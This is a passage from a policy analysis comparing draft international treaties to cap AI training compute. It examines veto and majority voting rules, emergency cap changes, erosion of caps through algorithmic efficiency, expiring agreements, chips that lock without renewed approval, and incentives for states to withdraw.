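| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Agency staff, and 30 days of silence counts as approval unless they extend the review | Inspectors from both states, or the run does not start | Keeps the restriction |
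| Pause a run | Agency staff | Agency staff, subject to either state's veto | Blocks the pause |
| Exempt a project | Two-thirds of the council, or the general rule applies | Agency staff, subject to either state's veto | Keeps the restriction |
| Inspect a suspected site | A council majority, or no inspection | Both states, or no inspection | Blocks the inspection |
| Sell chipmaking equipment to another member | The agency, with no presumption of approval | Both states, or no sale | Keeps the restriction |
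| Limit yearly chip production | No such clause | Both states, or no limit | Blocks the restriction |

Scher and colleagues count the consensus rule as an advantage because it helps the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax the cap. But the same rule lets one state block a tighter cap. They note that treaties that are hard to amend need other ways to grow stronger, and cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members have never amended but have adapted at conferences every five years. Under their own draft, all members are invited to a review conference every three years, but only the council can change the text.

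Under the book's draft treaty, eight of the fifteen council members can raise or lower the cap, and the ten elected members can outvote all five permanent ones. A meeting needs only ten members present, so six votes may be enough. Six members could also block every decision by staying away.

The book's draft makes it harder to exempt one project than to raise the cap for everyone. An exemption requires two-thirds of the council, which is ten votes if all fifteen members vote, while raising the cap requires a simple majority. Eight members who failed to exempt a single medical model could instead raise the cap for everyone, if the agency's director proposed it.

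Changing the voting procedure is much harder, since every state in the treaty must accept an amendment. If the council recommends one, it passes unless a state objects within 90 days. The United States could therefore be outvoted on the cap, and any small state could block a later amendment giving the United States a veto.

### Silence or two signatures

Under the book's draft, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the staff can extend their review as often as they like by giving notice. The developer's government can appeal to the director or the council, but the run has to wait until one of them steps in. The default is therefore permissive only when the staff do not respond. If the agency had too little money or too few experts to respond in time, runs would start without review.

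In the US-China draft, inspectors from both countries must be present at the facility and approve a training run in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand changes. A shortage of inspectors would therefore stop training, whereas under the book's draft a shortage of staff would let it proceed.

These approvals would cover fairly small projects. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Each government could therefore hold up many small projects in the other country, and the draft does not require it to give a reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, a state that refused everything its rival proposed blocked all 950 safe runs. The threat of retaliation might restrain both governments, or they might retaliate until neither could train anything above 10²² FLOP.

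Exemptions could reduce this problem. In both drafts, the agency can give a presumption of approval to runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would reverse the default for that whole category. But in the US-China draft, either state can veto the exemption.

### Emergency changes to the cap

Suppose researchers find a training method that makes runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous. Under either draft, the agency's director can immediately lower the cap to 10²³, because waiting would create a security risk. In the US-China draft, State B can refuse to extend the change, and the cap returns to 10²⁴ after 30 days. If State B later asks for a cap of 10²⁵, State A can veto that too. Both vetoes leave the cap at the treaty's 10²⁴, regardless of the evidence.

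A month of lower limits is still useful because inspectors could examine runs already under way and the director would have time to present the evidence. But as in the bargaining model, the evidence has to convince the state that would otherwise block the change. Under the book's draft, it instead has to convince a majority of the council, so one reluctant state cannot end the lower limits.

The emergency clause also has gaps that matter more when each state holds a veto:

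- It covers any urgent change, so the director could also raise the cap, perhaps to let a government train a model for defence against cyberattacks. A company could then finish a large run before the old cap returned.
- It does not specify whether a state can veto the change on the first day. Another clause gives each state a veto over the technical staff's decisions, which might include this one.
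- It does not forbid the director to issue the same change again after 30 days. Repeated renewals could make an emergency cap permanent without the council's approval, and one state could protect the director from dismissal.

The two states must also agree on the director, who serves a four-year term. If they cannot agree on a successor, nobody can use the emergency power. The World Trade Organization's appeals court similarly stopped working after the United States blocked new judges. The book's draft requires two-thirds of the council to appoint a director, so no single state could leave the post empty.

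### Unclear rules for ordinary changes

The US-China draft is unclear about what happens if the staff want a lower cap in ordinary times and one state does not respond. Under some clauses, the staff can only propose changes, and "proactive" council decisions need consensus. Without consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted". On this reading, a state can block a lower cap by not responding.

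Other clauses let the staff change the cap themselves, subject to a veto. The commentary describes quick decisions by the technical body that either state can veto. This suggests that a new cap takes effect and stays in force unless a state objects.

A state determined to block a lower cap can do so on either reading. The difference matters for a government that is slow, divided or reluctant to object in public. Such a government may let the cap fall if silence means consent, but it can keep the old cap without defending it if silence means refusal.

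The second reading would also make the emergency procedure rather odd, because an emergency change needs approval after 30 days, while an ordinary one would stand indefinitely if nobody objected. The director could make an emergency change and submit the same change through the ordinary procedure on the same day, and a reluctant state would then have to veto it openly to stop it. The draft sets no deadline for vetoes, so a state might also try to cancel a lower cap years after it took effect.

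The founders could fix this with one sentence stating whether a new cap needs approval or takes effect unless a state vetoes it by a certain date. The book's draft is clearer. Its council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and then votes, and a change fails unless most of those voting support it.

### Inspections that the suspected state can block

Under the US-China draft, both states must approve a challenge inspection. If American intelligence finds signs of a secret data centre in China, the United States can ask for an inspection, but China can refuse. Both states must also accept the individual inspectors.

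Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the opposite default. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. An AI agency could copy this rule. With only two council members, it could let an inspection proceed unless both objected. Its members would then need protection from frivolous requests, which the draft already partly provides by limiting challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

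Other clauses make the veto over inspections less serious. Inspectors already monitor declared data centres continuously, without a new vote, and the two states keep using their own intelligence services. If the staff decide they cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. But that is also a staff decision, so a state could apparently veto it to protect its own data centre.

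A state accused of a violation could also block the council from finding against it. Both drafts would still let a member act alone, on credible evidence, to stop a project that aims at superintelligence. The member could use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. The council reviews the action afterwards, but in the US-China draft, the state that acted could veto any criticism of itself.

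The default in such a dispute may therefore be a cyberattack or an airstrike instead of inaction. If the suspected state expects this, it may accept an inspection that it could veto. But a mistaken accusation would be much more dangerous.

### How a fixed cap loosens by itself

Because better algorithms need less computation, a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is 27 times as much.

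More recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a factor of about three from the falling price of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more.

The US-China draft's lead author has since made a far higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later developers match abilities that earlier models already had. The figure of 60 depends partly on subjective weights for different levels of ability. Estimates based on initial training alone are lower because they leave out later training and the imitation of stronger models. Under a cap, developers could still imitate any stronger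 models trained before the cap took effect.

The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP for comparison because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years | Cap needed after three years to offset the gain | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ |
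|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

Progress may be much slower under a cap than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017–2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that help more as developers use more computation. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computation had not grown.

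If only the other 12% continued under a cap, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 14%. After three years, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve only what 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP did at the start. That estimate is probably too low, because the study covers only initial training, and developers limited by a cap would have more reason to look for methods that work well below it. A single discovery can also matter more than the average rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

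### What erosion does to a veto

A veto can hold the cap at 10²⁴, but it cannot keep it as strict as it was when the states signed. A state that wants a looser rule can therefore veto every reduction and wait, without having to win a vote.

Suppose State A wants to cap computation at 10^24 and State B wants 10^25, both measured by what that much computation could do when they signed. They agree on 10^24. If a given amount of computation can do three times as much each year, the cap loosens by about half a power of ten a year, so after about two years it allows what State B wanted.

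After three years, the cap is equivalent to 25.4, which is too loose even for State B, so State B will accept a cut to as low as 24.6. The director, who makes the proposals under both drafts, could ask for 24.6, but State B would never accept the original 24. The erosion therefore stops near the level the more permissive state prefers, if that state judges the danger correctly and agrees to a cut in time.

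Majority voting handles this problem better. Under the book's draft, the council could lower the cap every year to keep pace with improvements in algorithms, even if the United States or China objected. The US-China draft gives better protection if most governments come to want a looser cap but the United States or China does not.

The limit on unmonitored chips also weakens over time. Both drafts require groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in monitored facilities. With a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to stay equally strict. If this continued, Barnett expects that governing AI through computation would eventually become infeasible, for example if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

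For this reason, both drafts also restrict research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue anyway, and would have the agency track it by testing models from approved runs. The agency would also have to update the list of restricted research as the field changed, but in their draft either state could block those updates. A veto could therefore speed up the erosion as well as stop the agency from correcting it.

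### Proposals without a voting rule

The agency in Aguirre's *Appendixes* can lower its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP as algorithms improve, but needs stronger evidence, such as provable safety guarantees, to raise it. Larger models stay prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap, so the default is restrictive.

Aguirre does not specify who votes. The agency settles the limits "via discussion with the signatories", which could mean that it consults governments and then decides. In that case, no state has a veto, and the agency can correct for erosion every year. If the signatories must all agree, each has a veto. If one of them blocks the correction, a threefold yearly gain would make the cap ten times looser in about two years.

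The high standard for raising the cap could partly make up for the missing voting rule, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want larger models. But someone still has to decide whether a guarantee is good enough. State A can reject good evidence if both great powers must agree, and the members can accept weak evidence if a majority is enough.

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise proposes a ban above an agreed threshold, but leaves the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations. Scholefield and colleagues report that members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Under general treaty law, an amendment lowering the cap would bind only the states that accept it, so without a special voting rule, a state could refuse the change and keep to the old cap.

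Domestic laws often avoid the problem by letting one body revise the number. Scholefield and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce under the Biden administration's order, and a California agency under a bill that never became law. Governments can delegate this power fairly safely at home because they can replace the officials or change the law. The United States and China could not each have that control over the same international director.

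### Keeping an emergency cap in force

An agency could let an emergency cut to a limit stand until both states agreed to end it. State A could then preserve a justified cut even if State B objected, but it could also preserve a mistaken one. Alternatively, an independent panel could review the cut within 30 days. The cut would lapse unless the panel confirmed it, and a confirmed cut would stand unless both states voted to end it.

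Suppose the director makes 100 emergency cuts, and half are justified. Each state and the panel independently misjudge 20% of the cuts. The table compares the three rules when both states judge honestly, and when State A always votes to keep a cut and State B always votes to end it.

| | Cut lapses unless both states extend it (US-China draft) | Cut stays unless both states end it | Panel must confirm the cut, then it stays unless both states end it |
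|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes: justified cuts lost, out of 50 | 18 | 2 | 11.6 |
| Honest votes: mistaken cuts kept, out of 50 | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Self-interested votes: justified cuts lost, out of 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Self-interested votes: mistaken cuts kept, out of 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

With honest votes, keeping cuts in force by default preserves 16 more justified cuts and 16 more mistaken ones. It is the better rule if losing a justified cut does more harm than keeping a mistaken one. If only one cut in ten were justified, losing a justified cut would have to do more than nine times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one.

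The panel does well in both cases because it adds another independent judgment. With honest votes, it preserves 6.4 more justified cuts than the draft's rule and only 1.6 more mistaken ones. When the states vote for their own advantage, it is the only one of the three rules under which the outcome still depends on the evidence. But the states would have to agree on who sits on the panel, and a single state could leave it without members.

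A stronger emergency power might also be used less often, because State B would have more reason to insist on a timid director or to refuse to appoint one. State B might also refuse to sign the treaty, since one decision by the director could leave it with a cap that only State A could remove.

When states vote on whether to end a cut, the only alternative should be the previous cap. Suppose caps are written as powers of ten, State A prefers 24, State B prefers 25, and the cap is 24. The director lowers it to 23 by mistake. Both states now want to raise it, and they will agree if they can vote only on restoring 24. If they can choose any number and State B makes the proposal, it can propose 25, which State A likes at least as much as 23. The cap could then end up ten times looser than it was before the mistake.

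### A cap that falls automatically

To deal with erosion, the founders could have the cap fall by a factor of three every year unless both states agreed to a different number. State A's veto would then protect the strictness of the rule as well as the number, because State B could no longer loosen the cap just by waiting.

The main risk is choosing the wrong rate. If efficiency only doubled each year, the cap would be 3.4 times stricter after three years than the founders intended. If it rose tenfold each year, the cap would be 37 times looser. Even at the right rate, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² FLOP after about four years. Every run that had once needed approval would then be illegal, including many harmless ones.

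Alternatively, a treaty could let either state lower the cap alone but require both to agree to raise it. This would correct for erosion without requiring a forecast. But State A could lower the cap whenever State B's companies were catching up, then veto any increase. The lower cap would also bind State A's companies, but this would do little to deter State A if they already had better models.

A formula based on measurements would avoid both a fixed forecast and a one-sided power. Both drafts let the agency test models from approved runs, so its staff could estimate each year how much less computation developers needed and lower the cap to match. The states would probably argue over which tests to use, so they would need to choose them before they knew the results. The estimates would also depend on a steady supply of new models, and the agency would have little to test if inspectors from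 the two states approved few runs.

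## AI restrictions that expire and chips that need renewed permission

If a compute cap works, the governments that agreed to it will eventually want to raise or end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a restriction that ends after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips that enforce rules, describe chips that stop working unless governments keep renewing their permission. If governments don't agree in time, Finke's plan leaves companies free to train anything, while the chips in Aarne and Petrie's plan may train nothing.

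### Conditions for relaxing a limit

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A relaxation condition is a test that must be passed before the cap rises, and a termination condition ends the agreement for good. Finke looked for such conditions in treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found no treaty that defines when its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

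Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the cap rises only if the risk has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate the result.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** every member can tell whether developers have met the condition.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

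The order depends on what governments believe. Finke assumes they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which would make them more willing to give up some sovereignty. He also assumes they expect large economic gains from AI, so they would care a great deal about knowing when it was safe to go ahead.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
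|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

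If an agreement sets no condition for relaxing its cap, the parties could still end it, because general treaty law lets them terminate a treaty at any time if they all consent. Each party would therefore hold a veto over ending the cap. Unanimous consent would be a fair sign that the risk had fallen, but one party's veto could also keep the cap in place after the danger had passed.

A global development project could give one state a less obvious veto. If the cap can rise only after a particular country has joined the project, that country can keep the cap in place by staying out.

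A record without incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about the models a cap forbids, because those are larger than the models in use. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke cites one database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

Progress in preparedness rates highest for accuracy, but someone has to measure it. The parties could ask a council of experts whether a catastrophe in the next 25 years would be much less likely with the agreement than without it. Governments might reject the answer because they may worry about different risks, with one mostly concerned about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. The parties could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether a capable model's safeguards withstand attacks by paid testers.

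Parties can disagree about whether a system has passed even a narrow test. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that required "no successful attack" would have to specify which kind of trial counted.

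### Five years to agree on an exit

Finke would have the parties restrict AI first and settle the conditions later, because nobody can yet write good ones. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study damage to the ozone layer but accepted no binding limits on emissions. The limits came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. But Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to leave unrestricted during the research stage.

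Under Finke's plan, the parties set up an organisation that, within five years, proposes conditions for relaxing the AI restrictions. The conditions must cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties accept them, the agreement moves to its next phase. If not, they can agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

The five years are a deadline for agreeing on the conditions, not for meeting them. But the agreement ends after that unless the states agree to extend it, so the default is permissive from then on. Suppose the organisation drafts strict conditions and State B wants lax ones. The table shows what each state would gain or lose from each outcome, compared with the agreement ending.

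| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement ends | 0 | 0 |
| Lax conditions | +1 | +2 |
| Strict conditions | +3 | −1 |
| The cap continues with no conditions for raising it | +2 | −2 |

State B rejects the strict conditions because it does better if the agreement ends. It also refuses an extension, which would prolong a cap it dislikes. State A has to choose between lax conditions and no agreement, so it accepts the lax ones.

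If the cap continued by default, the same two states would choose the strict conditions. State A would reject the lax conditions because it prefers the existing cap to them, and State B would accept the strict conditions to avoid a permanent cap.

Finke expects that requiring consent will guard against conditions that are too lax as well as too strict. Because the default here is no cap, however, State A gains nothing by rejecting lax conditions, so the requirement guards mainly against overly strict ones.

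A state that only wanted the cap gone would have an even easier task. It could refuse everything for five years and let the cap expire, without proposing repeal. It could also delay appointments to the organisation, so that there were no conditions to vote on when the five years ended.

The risk grows with the number of parties. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 signatories. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing an extension, all 33 would agree only about half the time. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could decide instead. If that subset were the United States and China, the chance of agreement would be 96%, though either could still end the cap alone.

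The nearest precedent Finke finds is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces for 15 years and provided for a five-year extension. A later treaty, New START, ran for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more, which the United States and Russia agreed to only a month before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired, which ended its limits without either government having to vote to remove them.

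There are still good reasons to accept a permissive default. Finke assumes that no signatory can shut down another's chips, so a state complies mostly to protect its reputation. If the agreement bound a state to a cap it no longer believed in, the state might secretly break the rules. An end date also makes a hesitant state more willing to sign, as in Dziuda and Loeper's argument for sunset clauses.

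Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, warns that reaching the necessary understanding could take decades of dedicated research. Researchers that far from a solution may not know what a good test for one would look like.

A milder default might keep both states negotiating. For example, if the states had not agreed on conditions after five years, the cap could rise tenfold and stay there until they did. State B could no longer end the cap by waiting, and State A would still have a reason to offer acceptable terms.

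### Chips that stop unless governments sign

Aarne and Petrie study a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and control what the chip may do. It could help owners prove how they use their chips, leaving governments to respond to violations. It could also enforce rules directly, for instance by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

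In the basic version of the enforcing system, a small group of approvers makes the rules:

1. The approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a digital key. The chips accept new rules only if every approver has signed them.
2. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that all owners have to install the latest version.
3. Before that date, the approvers can sign new rules together, or some of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.
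4. If they do neither, the chips lock or fall back to a stricter set of baseline rules.

Without the option to extend, any approver could stop all the chips, including its own, by withholding its signature. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, withholding consent frees everyone from the restrictions.

The two deadlines can produce the same cap. In the earlier bargaining model, whichever state made the proposal got its favourite cap when the default was 10³⁰ FLOP, which is effectively no limit. The same happens when the default is 10²⁰ FLOP, which would stop all but very small training runs.

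The state that fears a deadline less can demand more. Under Finke's agreement, that is a government content with no cap, while under expiring chip permissions it is a government that can manage without AI chips. The second government may simply have an economy that uses fewer AI chips than its rival's, and may not care much about safety.

### Extending the old rules

Aarne and Petrie added the option to extend because they worried that a single approver could make demands by threatening to block the whole system. How well the option works depends on the number of approvers.

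| Signatures needed to extend | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| All | Either can let the chips lock | Any one can let the chips lock |
| A majority | Either can let the chips lock | Any two together can let the chips lock |
| One | The chips lock only if both refuse | The chips lock only if all three refuse |

If the United States and China were the only approvers, the chips could require one approval or both, with no option in between. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a third approver, mainly to give those states a reason to cooperate. This would also allow a rule requiring two of three approvals, but any two approvers could then threaten to lock the chips unless the third gave them what they wanted.

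Some people might welcome such threats, which could help poorer states get a share of AI's benefits or help cautious states get stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting the single veto as a principle, on the grounds that AI development could affect everyone and should have the consent of all major stakeholders. They think this would be more feasible if research chips were separate from those that run existing models in critical systems. A veto could then stop research without shutting down a hospital's software.

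If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, they would almost always continue, while new restrictions would still need every approver's signature. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver then determines how cautious the system is, because a new restriction must be strict enough to help but lax enough for that approver to sign. Adding approvers can make this worse, because a newcomer may tolerate more risk than the rest.

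This conclusion depends on the default. If the old rules expire unless everyone signs, a cautious approver can refuse to renew them and demand stricter ones.

A supermajority vote could overrule an approver that was extremely strict or extremely permissive. Aarne and Petrie doubt that great powers would accept such a rule, since other states could use it against them, for example by slowing a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Major states would therefore have a strong incentive to negotiate for enough votes to block new rules. They might agree to majority rule if they were uncertain enough about who would end up in the minority.

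### A baseline and a one-way rule

The baseline rules would limit what anyone could lose if the approvers failed to agree. They could allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, and permanently allow the use of some models already judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because later rules could not take these uses away.

A generous baseline would make a missed deadline much less harmful. The approvers might not need a separate way to extend the old rules, and threatening not to sign would give them less leverage. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting if a state that disliked the new rules could return to the baseline.

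The baseline would still stop advanced AI research, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find an indefinite stop unacceptable. The baseline would also be technically hard to build into the first chips. A system that began without a baseline would therefore have its harshest default in its early years, when governments had the least experience of working together.

Approvers could also restrict what later approvers may do. A rule such as "no future change may disadvantage a particular state" is too vague for a chip to apply. Aarne and Petrie think a "ratchet", which only allows the rules to become more permissive, would be more feasible. Designers could create one by letting owners ignore updates, because owners would then install only those that gave them more freedom.

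A one-way rule protects chip owners from abusive restrictions later. It could suit a world that had just suffered a major AI accident, where governments agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about how large it was. They could forbid all computations above a moderate size and then add exceptions for the kinds they found to be safe.

The drawback is that nobody could tighten the rules in response to new evidence. Even a unanimous vote could not lower a limit that better algorithms had made less effective.

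A one-way rule could also make approvers reluctant to loosen restrictions. In the earlier trial-permission example, State A refused to lift a ban because State B would veto its return. Under a one-way rule, the ban could not return even if State B wanted it back, so a cautious approver would have more reason to refuse each exception. A rule meant to loosen restrictions over time might therefore keep them strict for longer. Temporary exceptions would reassure State A, but a true one-way rule does not allow them.

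### Who decides that AI is safe enough

In March 2026, Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, questioned people who want the United States and China to pause AI together. He asked what the two countries would have to achieve before resuming, who would decide whether they had achieved it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprints his questions.

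Ball also asked whether the United States would have to stop its investors from funding AI projects in other countries and its researchers from leaving to join them. Such controls, which Ball noted are common in autocracies, might have to last as long as the two governments disagreed about safety.

The default rule determines the outcome when only one state is satisfied that the cap can be raised or lifted. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both states must agree to raise the cap, so the doubtful state can keep it where it is. In Finke's plan, the satisfied state can end the cap by refusing to extend it.

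Repeated votes make this difference larger. Suppose the two states judge every year whether AI is safe enough to lift the cap. While AI is still dangerous, each state has a 5% chance per year of wrongly judging it safe. Once AI is safe, each has a 50% chance per year of recognising this. All the judgments are independent.

| | Cap stays unless both vote to lift it | Cap ends unless both vote to renew it |
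|---|---|---|
| Chance of lifting the cap too early, over ten dangerous years | 2.5% | 64% |
| Average number of yearly votes needed to lift it once AI is safe | 4 | 1.3 |

When a cap needs yearly renewal by both states, either can end it by wrongly refusing once, and over ten years they make twenty renewal decisions between them. Real governments tend to hold the same opinion from year to year, which would make an early end less likely but could make the delay in lifting the cap once AI is safe much longer. A government that benefits from the cap might never admit that AI had become safe.

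Scher and colleagues list some possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, but leave the details open. The conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The paper also cites a 2025 public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. American and Chinese scientists could each reach a consensus and still disagree with each other.

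Some critics of MIRI's approach say it has no exit plan. They would rather let AI advance under close control, because more capable models could help with safety research. They think a treaty that also restricts research would slow the work needed before the treaty could end.

Defenders reply that the treaty creates a body that can change the rules. Once developers can make a credible case that a system is safe, the body can judge that case, and its members will know far more than anyone writing conditions today. The critics answer that if this body starts approving more advanced AI, the result is much the same as under their own plan.

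The defenders' reply is reasonable about the standard of proof, which will probably improve with time. It is less convincing about the decision itself, because either government on the US-China draft's council can vote no for any reason. A detailed safety case would give the doubtful government specific arguments to answer but would not oblige it to change its vote.

*What happens after we stop AI*, an essay by a supporter of stopping, argues that the decision about what comes next can wait, just as someone whose house is on fire puts the fire out before deciding whether to use the stove again. It proposes using a pause to improve how societies make decisions, and giving everyone a say in what follows. A reader objected that stopping without a plan is bad policy when people already use AI widely and have invested heavily in it.

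Governments can postpone choosing the standard for resuming AI development, but when they sign the agreement they have to decide whether the restriction continues or ends if they never settle on one. Two governments would have to agree on when to resume, and each might suspect the other of wanting to control AI development alone.

A more detailed plan has the same difficulty. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China might do this. If researchers have not learned to make advanced AI safe, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

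*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China accepts a ban that also binds the United States.

Each country in the scenario can destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. If talks fail, force could therefore produce a result similar to the locked chips in Aarne and Petrie's system. According to the critique, a country whose economy relied less on AI might gain by carrying out the threat. The critique adds that a government could hardly tell a sincere alarm from a pretext, because experts may disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, whereas radar can detect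 a nuclear launch.

The plan's supporters replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. They argued that even loosely organised bargaining, with every country able to see the research, would be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but another objection in the critique is that the two governments probably would not sign without knowing how they would settle disputes. They may have opposing interests in whether the procedure favours restriction or permission when they disagree.

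The governments could narrow the dispute before they negotiate. Finke suggests asking AI experts in both countries which risks they fear and which safety methods they find most promising. He expects many contradictory answers now, but also some unexpected agreement. He also suggests that AI companies build on their existing requirements for releasing a model to develop conditions that could justify raising a cap. If experts in both countries had already accepted a test, either government would find it harder to dismiss later, when it knew which result it wanted.

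## Withdrawal and refusal to join

An AI agency's voting rules apply only to its members. A state that leaves or never joins is bound only by its own law. If that law sets no limit on training, the state has a permissive default, whatever the treaty's default was. A cap on training that other members protect with their vetoes therefore restrains a state only while it values membership more than leaving.

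### When leaving pays

Suppose State A refuses to raise a cap that State B dislikes. State B can give notice, obey the cap until the notice period ends, and then train larger models. State A will respond, but needs time to catch up. State B stays if

*g* × (*r* − *n*) < *c*

Here *g* is what State B gains from each year of being ahead, and *r* is the number of years State A needs to catch up, counted from the day State B gives notice. The notice period is *n* years, and *c* is everything State B loses by leaving, which could include sanctions, lost access to chips, and the danger of a race once State A drops the cap too.

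If each year ahead is worth 3, State A needs two years to catch up, and leaving costs 3, the notice period decides the matter:

| Notice period | State B's head start | Gain from leaving | Cost of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 20 months | 5 | 3 | State B leaves |
| 12 months | 12 months | 3 | 3 | State B is indifferent |
| 18 months | 6 months | 1.5 | 3 | State B stays |

State B could lengthen its head start by preparing in secret before it gives notice. A state that never joined gives no notice, so members can influence it only by making it less attractive to stay out, for example by refusing to sell it chips.

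State A's veto is also weaker if State B can leave. In the bargaining model, suppose the cap is 25, State A prefers 25 and State B prefers 28. If State B cannot leave, State A vetoes any increase and the cap stays at 25. But if State B can leave at no cost, and its departure ends the cap for both, the fallback is 30, effectively no limit. State B prefers 30 to 25, because 30 is two steps from its favourite and 25 is three. State A does best by offering 26, which State B likes as much as leaving. The cap rises by one step, which makes it ten times looser, even though State A still has its veto.

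If leaving were as bad for State B as an unfavorable one-step change in the cap, it would gain nothing by leaving, and State A could hold the cap at 25. If State B preferred a cap of 27, it could not credibly threaten to leave, because it would rather accept 25 than have no limit.

### Hard bargaining over lasting terms

Founders could impose heavy losses on states that leave, but this may make the agreement harder to reach. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that when states expect a long future together, they can enforce an agreement more easily, because a state that cheats risks losing many years of cooperation. But they also bargain harder over the terms, because they will live with the result for a long time.

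Suppose two states disagree about which of two caps to adopt, though both prefer either one to none. Each state loses 2 units of benefit for every year without a cap, and gains an extra 1 for every year the agreement lasts if its preferred cap is adopted. If the agreement will last three years, a state should hold out for another year only if it thinks the other has more than a two-thirds chance of giving way. If the agreement will last 20 years, a chance above one in ten is enough. When both states reason like this, they may go without a cap for years.

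In Dziuda and Loeper's model, states hesitate because they may want a different rule if conditions change, whereas Fearon's problem arises even if conditions never change.

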